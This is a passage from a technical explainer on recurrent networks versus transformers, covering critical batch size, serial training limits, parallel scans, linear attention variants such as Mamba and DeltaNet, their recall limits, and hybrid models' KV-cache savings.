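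But models with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how many arithmetic operations each design needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as many to reach a lower one, so the gap widened as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017. For those of 2023, they extrapolated a 352-fold gap between an LSTM and an early type of transformer.

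These figures count each operation the same whether the chip is busy or mostly idle, so an RNN's low utilisation would be a further disadvantage. The larger figures are much less certain than the smaller ones because the biggest LSTM in the experiments had only 20.5 million weights and the result is sensitive to the slope of the fitted curve. All the LSTMs in the main comparison also had a single layer. Two layers did worse in the team's tests, but residual connections had helped train GNMT's eight-layer stacks, so a stronger LSTM baseline may be possible.

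Other researchers have brought the LSTM back in a modified form. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes the previous state from the gates of the LSTM and of the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). *Minimal Convolutional RNNs Accelerate Spatiotemporal Learning* (2025) gives the equations of the reduced GRU, called minGRU. Its update is nearly the same as that of the 2016 QRNN, so a parallel scan can compute it. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* reports that the reduced networks rival modern models on a range of tasks, but they lack the nonlinear dependence on the previous state that made the original networks slow.

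xLSTM, which counts LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter among its developers, provides much larger-scale evidence. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with transformers of the Llama 2 type, a design from 2023, in 672 training runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion weights. For the same number of operations, xLSTM reached a lower loss across the whole range, because its way of combining information across positions costs less than attention and leaves more of the budget for a larger model.

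The xLSTM in these runs consists entirely of mLSTM cells, which can train in parallel along the text. It is a linear recurrence, like other designs that grew out of linear attention. Its success shows that a model without attention can compete at a scale of billions of weights. Beck and colleagues did not include the 1997 LSTM, so the results provide little evidence about it.

### Why larger batches couldn't rescue the LSTM

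In principle, an LSTM can keep any number of chips busy if it processes enough texts side by side. RNMT+ did this with 4,096 sentence pairs per batch, or 128 on each GPU. The limit is the critical batch size, which the Baidu team had already run into with its speech recognisers.

Each update uses a gradient that the model estimates from a sample of text. If the sample is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and averaging over twice as much text makes the update much better. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient itself, doubling the sample changes little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula that is equivalent to

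$$\frac{S_{\min}}{S} + \frac{E_{\min}}{E} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the number of updates and $E$ the amount of data needed to reach a given loss. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest possible updates, which requires a very large batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the least possible data, which requires a very small one. The critical batch size is $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. At this size, the run takes twice the minimum updates and data. Larger batches can save at most half of those updates, and the data needed rises rapidly.

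In one test, McCandlish and colleagues trained an LSTM of width 2,048 on news text. Its critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in training and averaged about 100,000 over the run. They found that this limit applies mainly to the total number of tokens, regardless of how they are divided into sequences. They trained on sequences of 20 tokens, so a batch of 100,000 tokens held 5,000 sequences that could run in parallel. With sequences of 1,000 tokens, the same batch would hold only 100, about a third of what the 4,096-wide LSTM layer in the earlier example needs to fill one H100.

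The limit, called the critical batch size, rises as the loss falls. It doubles with every 13% reduction in loss, and reached one to two million tokens for the largest models that Kaplan and colleagues could train. Making the model bigger doesn't directly raise the limit. At a given loss, McCandlish and colleagues found about the same noise in LSTMs of different sizes, and Kaplan and colleagues found about the same critical batch size in transformers of different sizes.

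More recent work finds that the limit grows with the length of the run. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit that puts it at $22.91 \times D^{0.47}$ tokens for a run on $D$ tokens, or 16 million tokens for a run on about 2.7 trillion. The limit also depends on the training method and on how it is defined. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, the fit gives about 1.2 million, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no loss of quality at 2 million.

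LSTMs may not be able to use batches as large as transformers can. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained both on the same collection of sentences and tuned the settings separately for each batch size. For both models, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed, then helped less and eventually not at all. The transformer continued to benefit at larger batch sizes than the LSTM did.

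Suppose, generously, that an LSTM can use a batch of 16 million tokens in sequences of 8,192. An H100 needs about 295 sequences in step with one another to stay busy with one recurrent layer, so

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{8{,}192} \approx 1{,}953 \text{ sequences}, \qquad \frac{1{,}953}{295} \approx 7 \text{ chips}$$

A transformer layer also needs about 295 items per chip, but its items are tokens, and they can come from the same sequence:

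$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{295} \approx 54{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The LSTM could use more than seven chips. If its 24 layers ran staggered in time, each on its own group of chips, it could use about 160. Keeping the weights in fast on-chip memory, as the persistent RNNs of 2016 did, would reduce the number of sequences each chip needs. Engineers could also divide one layer's weights among more chips, but those chips would have to exchange new hidden states at every position. That would require 8,192 exchanges in each forward pass, each of about 16 megabytes for 1,953 sequences at a width of 4,096. Chips that divide a transformer layer in the same way can exchange the results for many positions at once.

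### The shortest possible training run

Even with unlimited chips, a recurrent network's training run has a minimum duration:

$$T_{\min} = U \times L \times \tau$$

Here $U$ is the number of updates, $L$ is the length of the training sequences, and $\tau$ is the time for one serial step, including both the forward and backward passes. Training must run the updates in order because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced, and it must also process the positions within each update in order.

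Take a run on 16 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which makes a million updates. On an H100, a recurrent layer of width 4,096 takes at least 40 microseconds to read its weights at each position, so $\tau$ is about 80 microseconds with the backward pass:

$$T_{\min} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \times 80 \text{ microseconds} \approx 7.6 \text{ days}$$

That would be acceptable, but this layer is narrow for a large language model. A layer four times as wide has 16 times as many weights, which raises the minimum to about 121 days unless engineers divide the layer among chips. Using sequences of 131,072 tokens, in batches with the same total number of tokens, also raises the minimum to about 121 days. A run with both changes would take more than five years. For a transformer, the minimum is the number of updates times the number of layers times the time per layer. Longer sequences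 add attention work, but more chips can share it.

None of the three factors is easy to reduce. The fit in *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of about 37 million tokens for this run. By the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, even an unlimited batch would then cut the number of updates only from a million to about 300,000, and it would require vastly more data. Shorter sequences reduce $L$, but if the state starts from zero in each one, training can't teach the network to use anything further back. The remaining factor, $\tau$, depends on the chip.

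Larger computing budgets made this worse for recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues' fits showed that the best use of a larger budget was mostly to train a bigger model, with larger batches and hardly any more updates. Parallel chips can handle that kind of growth, but in an RNN a bigger layer makes every serial step slower. Later research found that the amount of data, $D$, should grow as fast as the model. If the critical batch size grows as $D^{0.47}$, then a hundred times as much data takes about 11 times as many updates, and an RNN has to run all $L$ steps in sequence for each one.

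### Cost, software and the hardware lottery

A developer with a fixed budget wants the lowest loss it can buy. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss as proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. By that fit, if an architecture needs ten times as much chip time as a transformer for the same result, its loss on an equal budget is about 12% higher. Matching the transformer would cost ten times as much. The extra $9,000 might be tolerable for a $1,000 experiment, but a $10 million run would need an extra $90 million. Developers therefore had less reason to try a slower design as runs grew.

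Chips and software then developed to suit the large training runs. In 2017 NVIDIA's V100 introduced tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices in hardware. The H100's tensor cores provide its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and only programs with large matrix products come close to it. Engineers also kept finding faster ways to run attention, such as FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations that Gundlach and colleagues count. An LSTM depends on specialised routines like those in cuDNN, and a researcher who changes its gates may have to write new routines before finding out whether the change helps.

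In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argued that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to depart from established approaches. The transformer's design also reflects the pressure to suit existing hardware and software. Additive attention, used in earlier translation models, has similar theoretical complexity, but Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention because it can use highly optimised matrix code.

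The hardware lottery has some problems as a full explanation of the LSTM's defeat. ByteNet and ConvS2S suited the same chips as the transformer but also lost to it. The LSTM did worse than the transformer with the same number of weights in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, and with the same number of operations in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. A chip better suited to RNNs would not have changed either result. The transformer's short paths between positions also help it learn on any hardware.

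A defender of Hooker's view can reply that research effort follows the hardware too. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. RNMT+ supports this reply, since it gained about two BLEU points over GNMT on English–French and nearly four on English–German, largely from techniques that researchers had developed for other models. But tuning would have to help the LSTM language model far more than it has helped the transformer. The changes to the transformer since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better normalisation and position encodings, together cut computation by less than a factor of ten, and the LSTM was already behind by a factor of 29 in small experiments.

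## 2017 to 2026: Linear recurrences that can be trained in parallel

An alternative to tuning the LSTM was to make the recurrence linear, as in the QRNN of 2016, so that a parallel scan could compute it. Researchers took several more years to find linear recurrences that could compete with transformers on language.

### A parallel scan by hand

Take a state with one element and the update $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. The pair $(a_t, b_t)$ fully describes what step $t$ does to the old state. Doing step 1 and then step 2 has an effect of the same form, with the pair

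$$(a_2, b_2) \bullet (a_1, b_1) = (a_2 a_1,\; a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

This operation is associative, because merging three steps gives $(a_3a_2a_1,\; a_3a_2b_1 + a_3b_2 + b_3)$ whether the chip starts with the first two or the last two. The chip can therefore merge many pairs at the same time.

The table shows eight steps, starting from $h_0 = 0$. In round 1, the chip merges each pair with the one just before it. In round 2, it merges each result with the one two places back, and in round 3, with the one four places back. Pairs with nothing that far back stay unchanged.

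| Position | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| 4 | (0.5, 6) | (0.5, 6) | (0.25, 8) | (0.25, 8) |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 4) | (0.125, 4.5) | (0.125, 5) |
| 6 | (1, 3) | (0.5, 4) | (0.25, 7) | (0.125, 8) |
| 7 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.125, 3.5) | (0.0625, 4) |
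| 8 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.25, 4) | (0.0625, 6) |

The second number in each final pair is the state at that position. Working through the steps in order gives the same states: 4, 4, 4, 8, 5, 8, 4 and 6. Each round doubles the number of steps a pair can cover, so a million positions need 20 rounds.

This simple version does extra arithmetic because every round processes most positions. In 2017, Martin and Cundy used a version that needs less. Each processor merges its stretch of the sequence into one pair. A short scan across the processors then finds the state at the start of each stretch, and each processor fills in the states within its stretch. They kept the transition matrices diagonal because merging two full $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations.

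On one sequence of 65,536 steps with 32 features, their scan ran 42 times as fast as a serial program. On 256 steps it was more than four times slower because of the time spent passing data between processors. The ninefold training speedup they reported for whole networks also came from sequences of 65,536 steps. At 4,096 steps the largest gain was 38%, so the scan did little to speed up training on texts of the length that language models then used.

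The method fails when the loop contains a nonlinear function. If $h_t = \tanh(a_t h_{t-1} + b_t)$, two steps give $\tanh(a_2 \tanh(a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2)$, and in general no single pair $(a, b)$ reproduces that function in one step. The chip could still store the combined function, but its description would get longer with every merge, and evaluating 500 merged steps would still take 500 steps.

A cleverer algorithm probably can't remove this obstacle entirely. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how many layers of simple logic gates each kind of network needs. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a linear recurrence needs about three times as many as a transformer. A nonlinear RNN probably needs 16 to 20 times as many as a transformer, and more if its numbers can have many digits. The result for nonlinear RNNs depends on unproven conjectures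 in complexity theory that most specialists believe.

A network with linear recurrence can still be nonlinear overall, because its layers can have nonlinear functions between them. However, the number of nonlinear operations it performs in sequence depends on the number of layers rather than the length of the text. This limits state tracking, the exact record-keeping that some tasks require.

### From a vector to a matrix

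The networks that Martin and Cundy accelerated carried a vector from step to step. Many later designs carry a matrix, which holds far more. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, trace this approach to work by Katharopoulos and colleagues in 2020, which started from attention. Without the softmax, the output of attention at position $t$ is $\sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$, and a layer can build up this sum as it goes:

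$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

In linear attention, each step adds a link between a key and a value to the state $S_t$, and a query similar to that key retrieves the value. The state stays the same size however long the text gets. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, a recent production model, the state is a 128 by 128 matrix, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

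A plain scan handles such states badly, because it has to store one at every position. At two bytes per number, a 128 × 128 state takes about 33 kilobytes, while the query, key and value at that position take 768 bytes together. A text of 4,096 tokens would need 134 megabytes for a single head. Yang and colleagues found that this memory traffic offsets the benefit of parallelism. The recurrence's element-by-element updates also can't use the GPU's tensor cores.

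### Working in chunks

Current programs instead split the text into chunks of $C$ tokens. Let $Q_{[n]}$, $K_{[n]}$ and $V_{[n]}$ hold the queries, keys and values of chunk $n$, and let $S_{[n]}$ be the state at its start. Then

$$S_{[n+1]} = S_{[n]} + K_{[n]}^\top V_{[n]}$$

$$O_{[n]} = Q_{[n]} S_{[n]} + \left(Q_{[n]} K_{[n]}^\top \odot M\right) V_{[n]}$$

where $M$ is a mask with 0 for later positions and 1 for the rest.

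For 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64, the chip first computes $K_{[n]}^\top V_{[n]}$ for all 64 chunks in parallel. It then adds these matrices in order to get the state at the start of each chunk, and uses those states to compute the outputs of all chunks in parallel. The first term of $O_{[n]}$ adds what earlier chunks stored, and the second compares the tokens within a chunk with one another, as attention does. Only the middle stage is serial. It takes 64 small steps instead of 4,096, and the chip stores 64 states. A scan could cut the 64 steps to six rounds, but *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) describes running them in order as the standard method.

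Chunks of one token give the plain recurrence, and a single chunk for the whole text gives attention. With chunks of $C$ tokens, the work is on the order of $TCd + Td^2$ for a text of $T$ tokens and vectors of width $d$, compared with $T^2d$ for attention. The plain recurrence needs fewer operations than the chunked form, but nearly all the operations in the chunked form are matrix multiplications, which the tensor cores on NVIDIA's A100 do about 16 times as fast as the chip's ordinary units. Yang and colleagues' program for a linear attention layer ran faster than FlashAttention-2 even on texts of about 1,000 tokens.

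### Choosing what to forget

The first designs used the same transition at every position. In the state space model S4, an input's effect on later outputs depends only on how long ago it arrived. The layer is then equivalent to a convolution, which a chip can compute for all positions at once during training. The model switches to the recurrent form to generate output. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues (2023) achieved similar results on long-sequence tests with a simple diagonal recurrence and careful initialisation. RetNet multiplied a matrix state by a fixed number below 1 at each step. RWKV, a family of recurrent language models, also began with fixed decay rates.

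A layer with a fixed decay can't keep a name for 1,000 tokens and drop a comma immediately. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the transition depend on the current token, which let the layer store some inputs and ignore others. The layer could no longer be trained as a convolution, so Gu and Dao wrote a scan that kept the states in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. This avoided moving the states to and from slower memory but limited their size.

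Yang and colleagues tested their own design, gated linear attention (GLA), which has a separate input-dependent decay for each row of the state. They trained GLA, a transformer, Mamba and RetNet on 100 billion tokens, each with 1.3 billion weights. Average accuracy over six language benchmarks was 51.0% for GLA, 50.9% for the transformer, 50.0% for Mamba and 48.9% for RetNet. The transformer predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the other three. RWKV also adopted input-dependent decay in its sixth version.

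Mamba-2 simplified the decay to one number $\alpha_t$ per head. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that this recurrence gives exactly the same outputs as a form of attention without softmax, in which the mask holds products of the decays:

$$M_{ij} = \alpha_i \alpha_{i-1} \cdots \alpha_{j+1} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

An earlier token therefore counts for less if the layer has decayed its state more since then. This link let Mamba-2 use the chunked algorithm, which ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed states eight times as large. The algorithm was faster than FlashAttention-2 on sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, and six times as fast at 16,000. A Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion weights also did better on standard benchmarks than a 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open transformer trained on the same data.

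### Overwriting instead of adding

Decay fades everything in a head's state together, but a text often changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the state links a key to the value 3, and the text then links the same key to 5. Linear attention adds the two and returns 8. DeltaNet first reads the value stored under the key and then writes only the difference:

$$u_t = v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t u_t^\top$$

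If a key of length 1 has a stored value of 3 and the new value is 5, $\beta_t = 1$ replaces the 3 with 5, and $\beta_t = 0.5$ moves it to 4. This update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored value and the new one, as *FG²-GDN* (2026) explains.

Substituting $u_t$ gives $S_t = R_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$, where $R_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$. The update is still linear in the old state, so consecutive steps can still be combined into one. But the transition matrix $R_t$ is no longer diagonal, and each write within a chunk depends on the ones before it. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gave an algorithm that processes each chunk mostly with matrix products. Current versions also solve a small triangular system of equations for each chunk.

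Later designs combined overwriting with decay, then gave the layer finer control over both. In the table, $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a separate decay for each element of the key, and $e_t$ and $w_t$ are vectors of gates.

| Design | New state $S_t$ | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (2020) | $S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Matrix state |
| RetNet (2023) | $\gamma S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | Fixed decay |
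| Mamba-2 (2024) | $\alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | One input-dependent decay per head |
| DeltaNet (parallel form 2024) | $R_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | Overwriting |
| Gated DeltaNet (2025) | $\alpha_t R_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | Overwriting and decay |
| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | $R_t D_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | Separate decay for each key element |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 (2026) | $(I - k_t (e_t \odot k_t)^\top) D_t S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^\top$ | Separate gates for erasing and writing |

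Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, measured what overwriting contributes by training a version of their 1.3-billion-weight model that kept all the gates but only added to the state. Its predictions of Wikipedia text were slightly worse: perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 15.90 to 16.28. Its accuracy on three tests of finding a fact in a long text fell by 7 to 18 points. Overwriting therefore seems to matter much more for retrieving stored facts than for predicting text on average.

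*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the additive update but let each step write a mix of the current and previous inputs. It also let the transition rotate the state, which helps with state tracking. A third change, used in a variant called MIMO, makes better use of the chip during generation, when updating a Mamba state takes only about 2.5 operations per byte moved, far below the H100's threshold. MIMO makes four writes to the state at each step, which raises the arithmetic up to fourfold with little extra time. Its training programs take about twice as long to run as those of the basic version.

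Lahoti and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns show accuracy at extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) and from documents (FDA).

| Model | Average of language benchmarks | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
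| Mamba-3, MIMO variant | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

On the language benchmarks, every linear recurrence now matches or beats the transformer. In tests by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 53.1% and a transformer scored 50.9%. The size of the lead depends on the baseline. Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer by 1.2 points in their tests and by 0.4 in those of Lahoti and colleagues, although both groups used the same amount of training text from the same collection.

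The speed advantage grows with length. For 512 tokens, Mamba-3 and a Llama transformer with about a billion weights took about the same time to process a prompt and generate text. For 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 was seven times as fast. All of that gain came from generation, since the transformer processed the 16,384-token prompt in a quarter less time. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured the training speed of a model that combines Gated DeltaNet-2 with attention over about the last 2,000 tokens. On an H100, its speed fell only from 38,000 to 36,100 tokens per second as the texts got longer, while the transformer slowed sharply.

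More variants keep appearing. *Muir* (2026), from November, changes how a linear attention layer sets its gates and reads its state.

### What a fixed-size state loses

The two extraction columns reveal a weakness that better benchmark averages hide. The transformer finds twice as many facts in documents as the best linear model, because it keeps the key and value of every token, while a linear recurrence has to fit the whole text into one matrix. For keys of length 1, reading linear attention's state with the key $k_j$ returns

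$$S^\top k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The sum is interference from the other associations stored in the state. It is zero if all the other keys are perpendicular to $k_j$, but with 128 elements per key, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, so if the state stores more associations than that, some must interfere.

Better gates can reduce interference, but they can't remove the limit. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives a ceiling on recall from the number of bits in the state, and this ceiling applies however the model forgets and writes. By the paper's formula, a 128 × 128 state with 16 bits per number could hold at most about 18,800 associations for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

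Trained models recall far fewer pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to store random pairs of tokens and return the second token of a pair when given the first. The models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or one for every 36 with a larger vocabulary. At one pair per 36 numbers, a 128 × 128 state holds about 455 pairs. Adding weights elsewhere in the model or rearranging the heads made little difference if the state stayed the same size.

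A full layer has several heads and can store thousands of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave one DeltaNet layer, with the same state size as a layer in their language models, 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, and it retrieved 3,442 of them. The same kind of layer did much worse in a model trained only on ordinary text. They gave a transformer and a DeltaNet model, each with 340 million weights, a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by a repeat of it. The transformer predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens correctly, and DeltaNet predicted 56%. When the passage was 4,096 tokens long, DeltaNet did little better than if it had never seen the passage.

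Ordinary text provides little training signal for this skill. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's test text completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context. On all other tokens, four linear models predicted about as well as the transformer. The gap was widest where a rare token reappeared after the same preceding token at least 512 tokens later. In those cases, the transformer gave the correct token 1.7 to 2.3 times the probability that the linear models did. Such failures barely affect the average loss over all tokens, which helps explain how linear models can match transformers on perplexity and still do badly at extraction.

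Targeted training closes much of the gap between linear models and transformers. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that a model predicts better with a long context. With both changes throughout training, a model using Kimi Delta Attention extracted 48.9% of facts correctly, close to the 52.1% of a normally trained transformer. Its perplexity on general text rose by 1.8. The comparison somewhat favors the linear model because transformers also benefit from such training. The models tested were also small.

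*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) likewise attributes part of the problem to training. In its experiments, a small convolution before the recurrence fixed one kind of failure, and training on gradually longer distances fixed another. The remaining failures occurred when there were more facts than the state could hold, when distances exceeded those in training, and when the model couldn't predict what a later question would be about. Training can't do much about the limit on what the state can hold, and the need to predict later questions is a basic disadvantage of a compressed state. A transformer can select what to look up after the question arrives, but a linear recurrence must select what to keep as it processes the text.

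Models with a fixed-size state still sometimes outperform transformers on long texts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 and a transformer on texts of about 4,000 tokens, then hid a number in 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler. Gated DeltaNet-2 found the number 97.8% of the time and the transformer never did, probably because the transformer's way of encoding positions fails beyond the training length. When the filler was ordinary prose, which puts many more competing associations into the state, Gated DeltaNet-2 found the number only 39.2% of the time. On real documents short enough for both models, it averaged 29.9% across six recall tasks, compared with the transformer's 38.1%. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use linear layers mostly alongside some attention layers, which can look up exact details that the state has lost.

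## 2024 to 2026: Hybrid models and the memory bill of generation

By the time Lahoti and colleagues made that prediction, several companies had released hybrid models, which mix attention layers with linear-recurrent ones. Hybrids are attractive mainly because they need fewer computing resources to generate text, which even a transformer must do one token at a time.

### What the chip reads for each new token

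Every attention layer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to process a new one. Programs store these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the chip reads the model's weights and the whole cache for each token it generates.

Batching lets one read of the weights serve hundreds of users, but each user's cache must be read separately because each user has a different text. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka describes a model in which 48 query heads share eight sets of keys and values in each layer. The chip uses each stored number for six queries, or about six operations per byte, while an H100 needs nearly 300 to stay busy. The caches for long texts also take up more memory, so fewer users can share each read of the weights.

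*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the number of stored elements as

$$2 \times L_a \times H_{kv} \times d \times T$$

for $L_a$ attention layers, $H_{kv}$ sets of keys and values per layer, $d$ elements in each key or value, and $T$ tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, eight of the 32 layers use attention, with four sets of 256 elements each. The cache therefore grows by 16,384 numbers per token, or 33 kilobytes at 16 bits. The other 24 layers use Gated DeltaNet, and their states hold 12.6 million numbers however long the text is. If those layers used attention too, their share of the cache would outgrow the states after only 256 tokens.

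The difference matters most for very long texts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and accepts up to a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 use latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running language models, puts this compressed cache at about 1.125 kilobytes per token and layer on each GPU. With the model spread over eight GPUs, the recurrent states take about 54 megabytes on each. For one user's text, each GPU stores:

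| Length of text | Cache of the 24 attention layers | States of the 69 recurrent layers | Cache if all 93 layers used attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 3.5 GB | 0.054 GB | 13.4 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 27 GB | 0.054 GB | 105 GB |

At the H100's memory bandwidth, reading 27 gigabytes for each new token takes about 8 milliseconds, and reading 105 gigabytes would take 31. At a million tokens, one attention layer stores about 1,400 times as much as one recurrent layer. These figures include the savings from compression. Ordinary attention with the same number of heads would store 48 kilobytes per token in each layer, or about 4.5 terabytes for 93 layers and a million tokens.

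### Models that mix the two

AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024) was an early large hybrid. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which cuts the cache to about an eighth. In 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, which interleaved full attention with lightning attention, a form of linear attention. Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids use Mamba-2 for their recurrent layers.

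Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025), a 48-billion-weight predecessor of K3, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Moonshot also trained an attention-only version with the same recipe and reported that the hybrid did better on every task it tested. The hybrid needed up to 75% less cache and, at a million tokens, generated text up to six times as fast.

Alibaba first combined Gated DeltaNet with attention in Qwen3-Next and kept the combination in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Qwen3.5 uses the same three-to-one ratio as Kimi Linear. According to *HYPIC* (2026), each attention layer in the 35-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 needs 256 megabytes of memory for a text of 128,000 tokens, while each recurrent layer needs one megabyte.

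A higher ratio of linear to attention layers shrinks the cache further. Ring-2.5-1T has seven linear layers for every attention layer, which cuts the cache about eightfold. Latent attention shrinks the remaining cache by another factor of 4.5, so *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) puts the total reduction at about 36-fold.

The few attention layers left in a hybrid model can still limit its speed and capacity. Qwen3.5-27B keeps full attention in 16 of its 64 layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that, on long texts, the full-attention layers of such models take up most of the time per token and determine how many users a server can handle.

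Like recurrence, sliding-window attention shrinks the cache. A layer attends only to the most recent tokens and discards older keys and values. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three designs with about 7.4 billion weights each on a text of about 256,000 tokens. Full attention needs 32 gigabytes of cache, a three-to-one hybrid with Gated DeltaNet needs 7, and a hybrid with 128-token windows needs 5. The windowed hybrid needs less than the recurrent one because it keeps full attention in only five layers instead of seven. The case for recurrence over windows therefore depends on how well a recurrent state preserves the information a window would discard.

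### MiniMax returns to full attention

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. The company had previously built two large hybrids, MiniMax-01 and M1. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the switch to full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The most important reason was quality. During the development of MiniMax-01, hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines several facts to reach an answer. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that no cheaper variant reliably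 matched full attention across reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

Some of MiniMax's evidence concerns sliding-window attention. In results quoted by Raschka, a windowed version of M2 matched full attention on two retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens, but scored 72 to full attention's 90 when finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens. According to Sun, the team had converted a partly trained model to sliding windows, and further training could hardly change the attention patterns formed early on. These results are therefore weak evidence about a recurrent hybrid trained from the start.

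Sun also listed engineering problems. Linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and M1 had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Many linear designs were limited by memory bandwidth even in training. In theory, they need less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but Sun argued that serving software wasn't mature enough to achieve this in practice. For example, it was unclear how best to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

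Sun expected all of these engineering problems to be solvable, but many readers took the decision as proof that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) disputed that reading from the perspective of a team building hybrids.

One of the problems was prefix caching, which reuses stored work when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Coding agents constantly send such requests, repeating the same files and history at every step. With attention, a server can reuse the keys and values up to the point where two texts diverge. A recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server needs a copy of the state saved at exactly that point. Saving a copy at every token would take too much memory, because a state is much larger than one token's keys and values.

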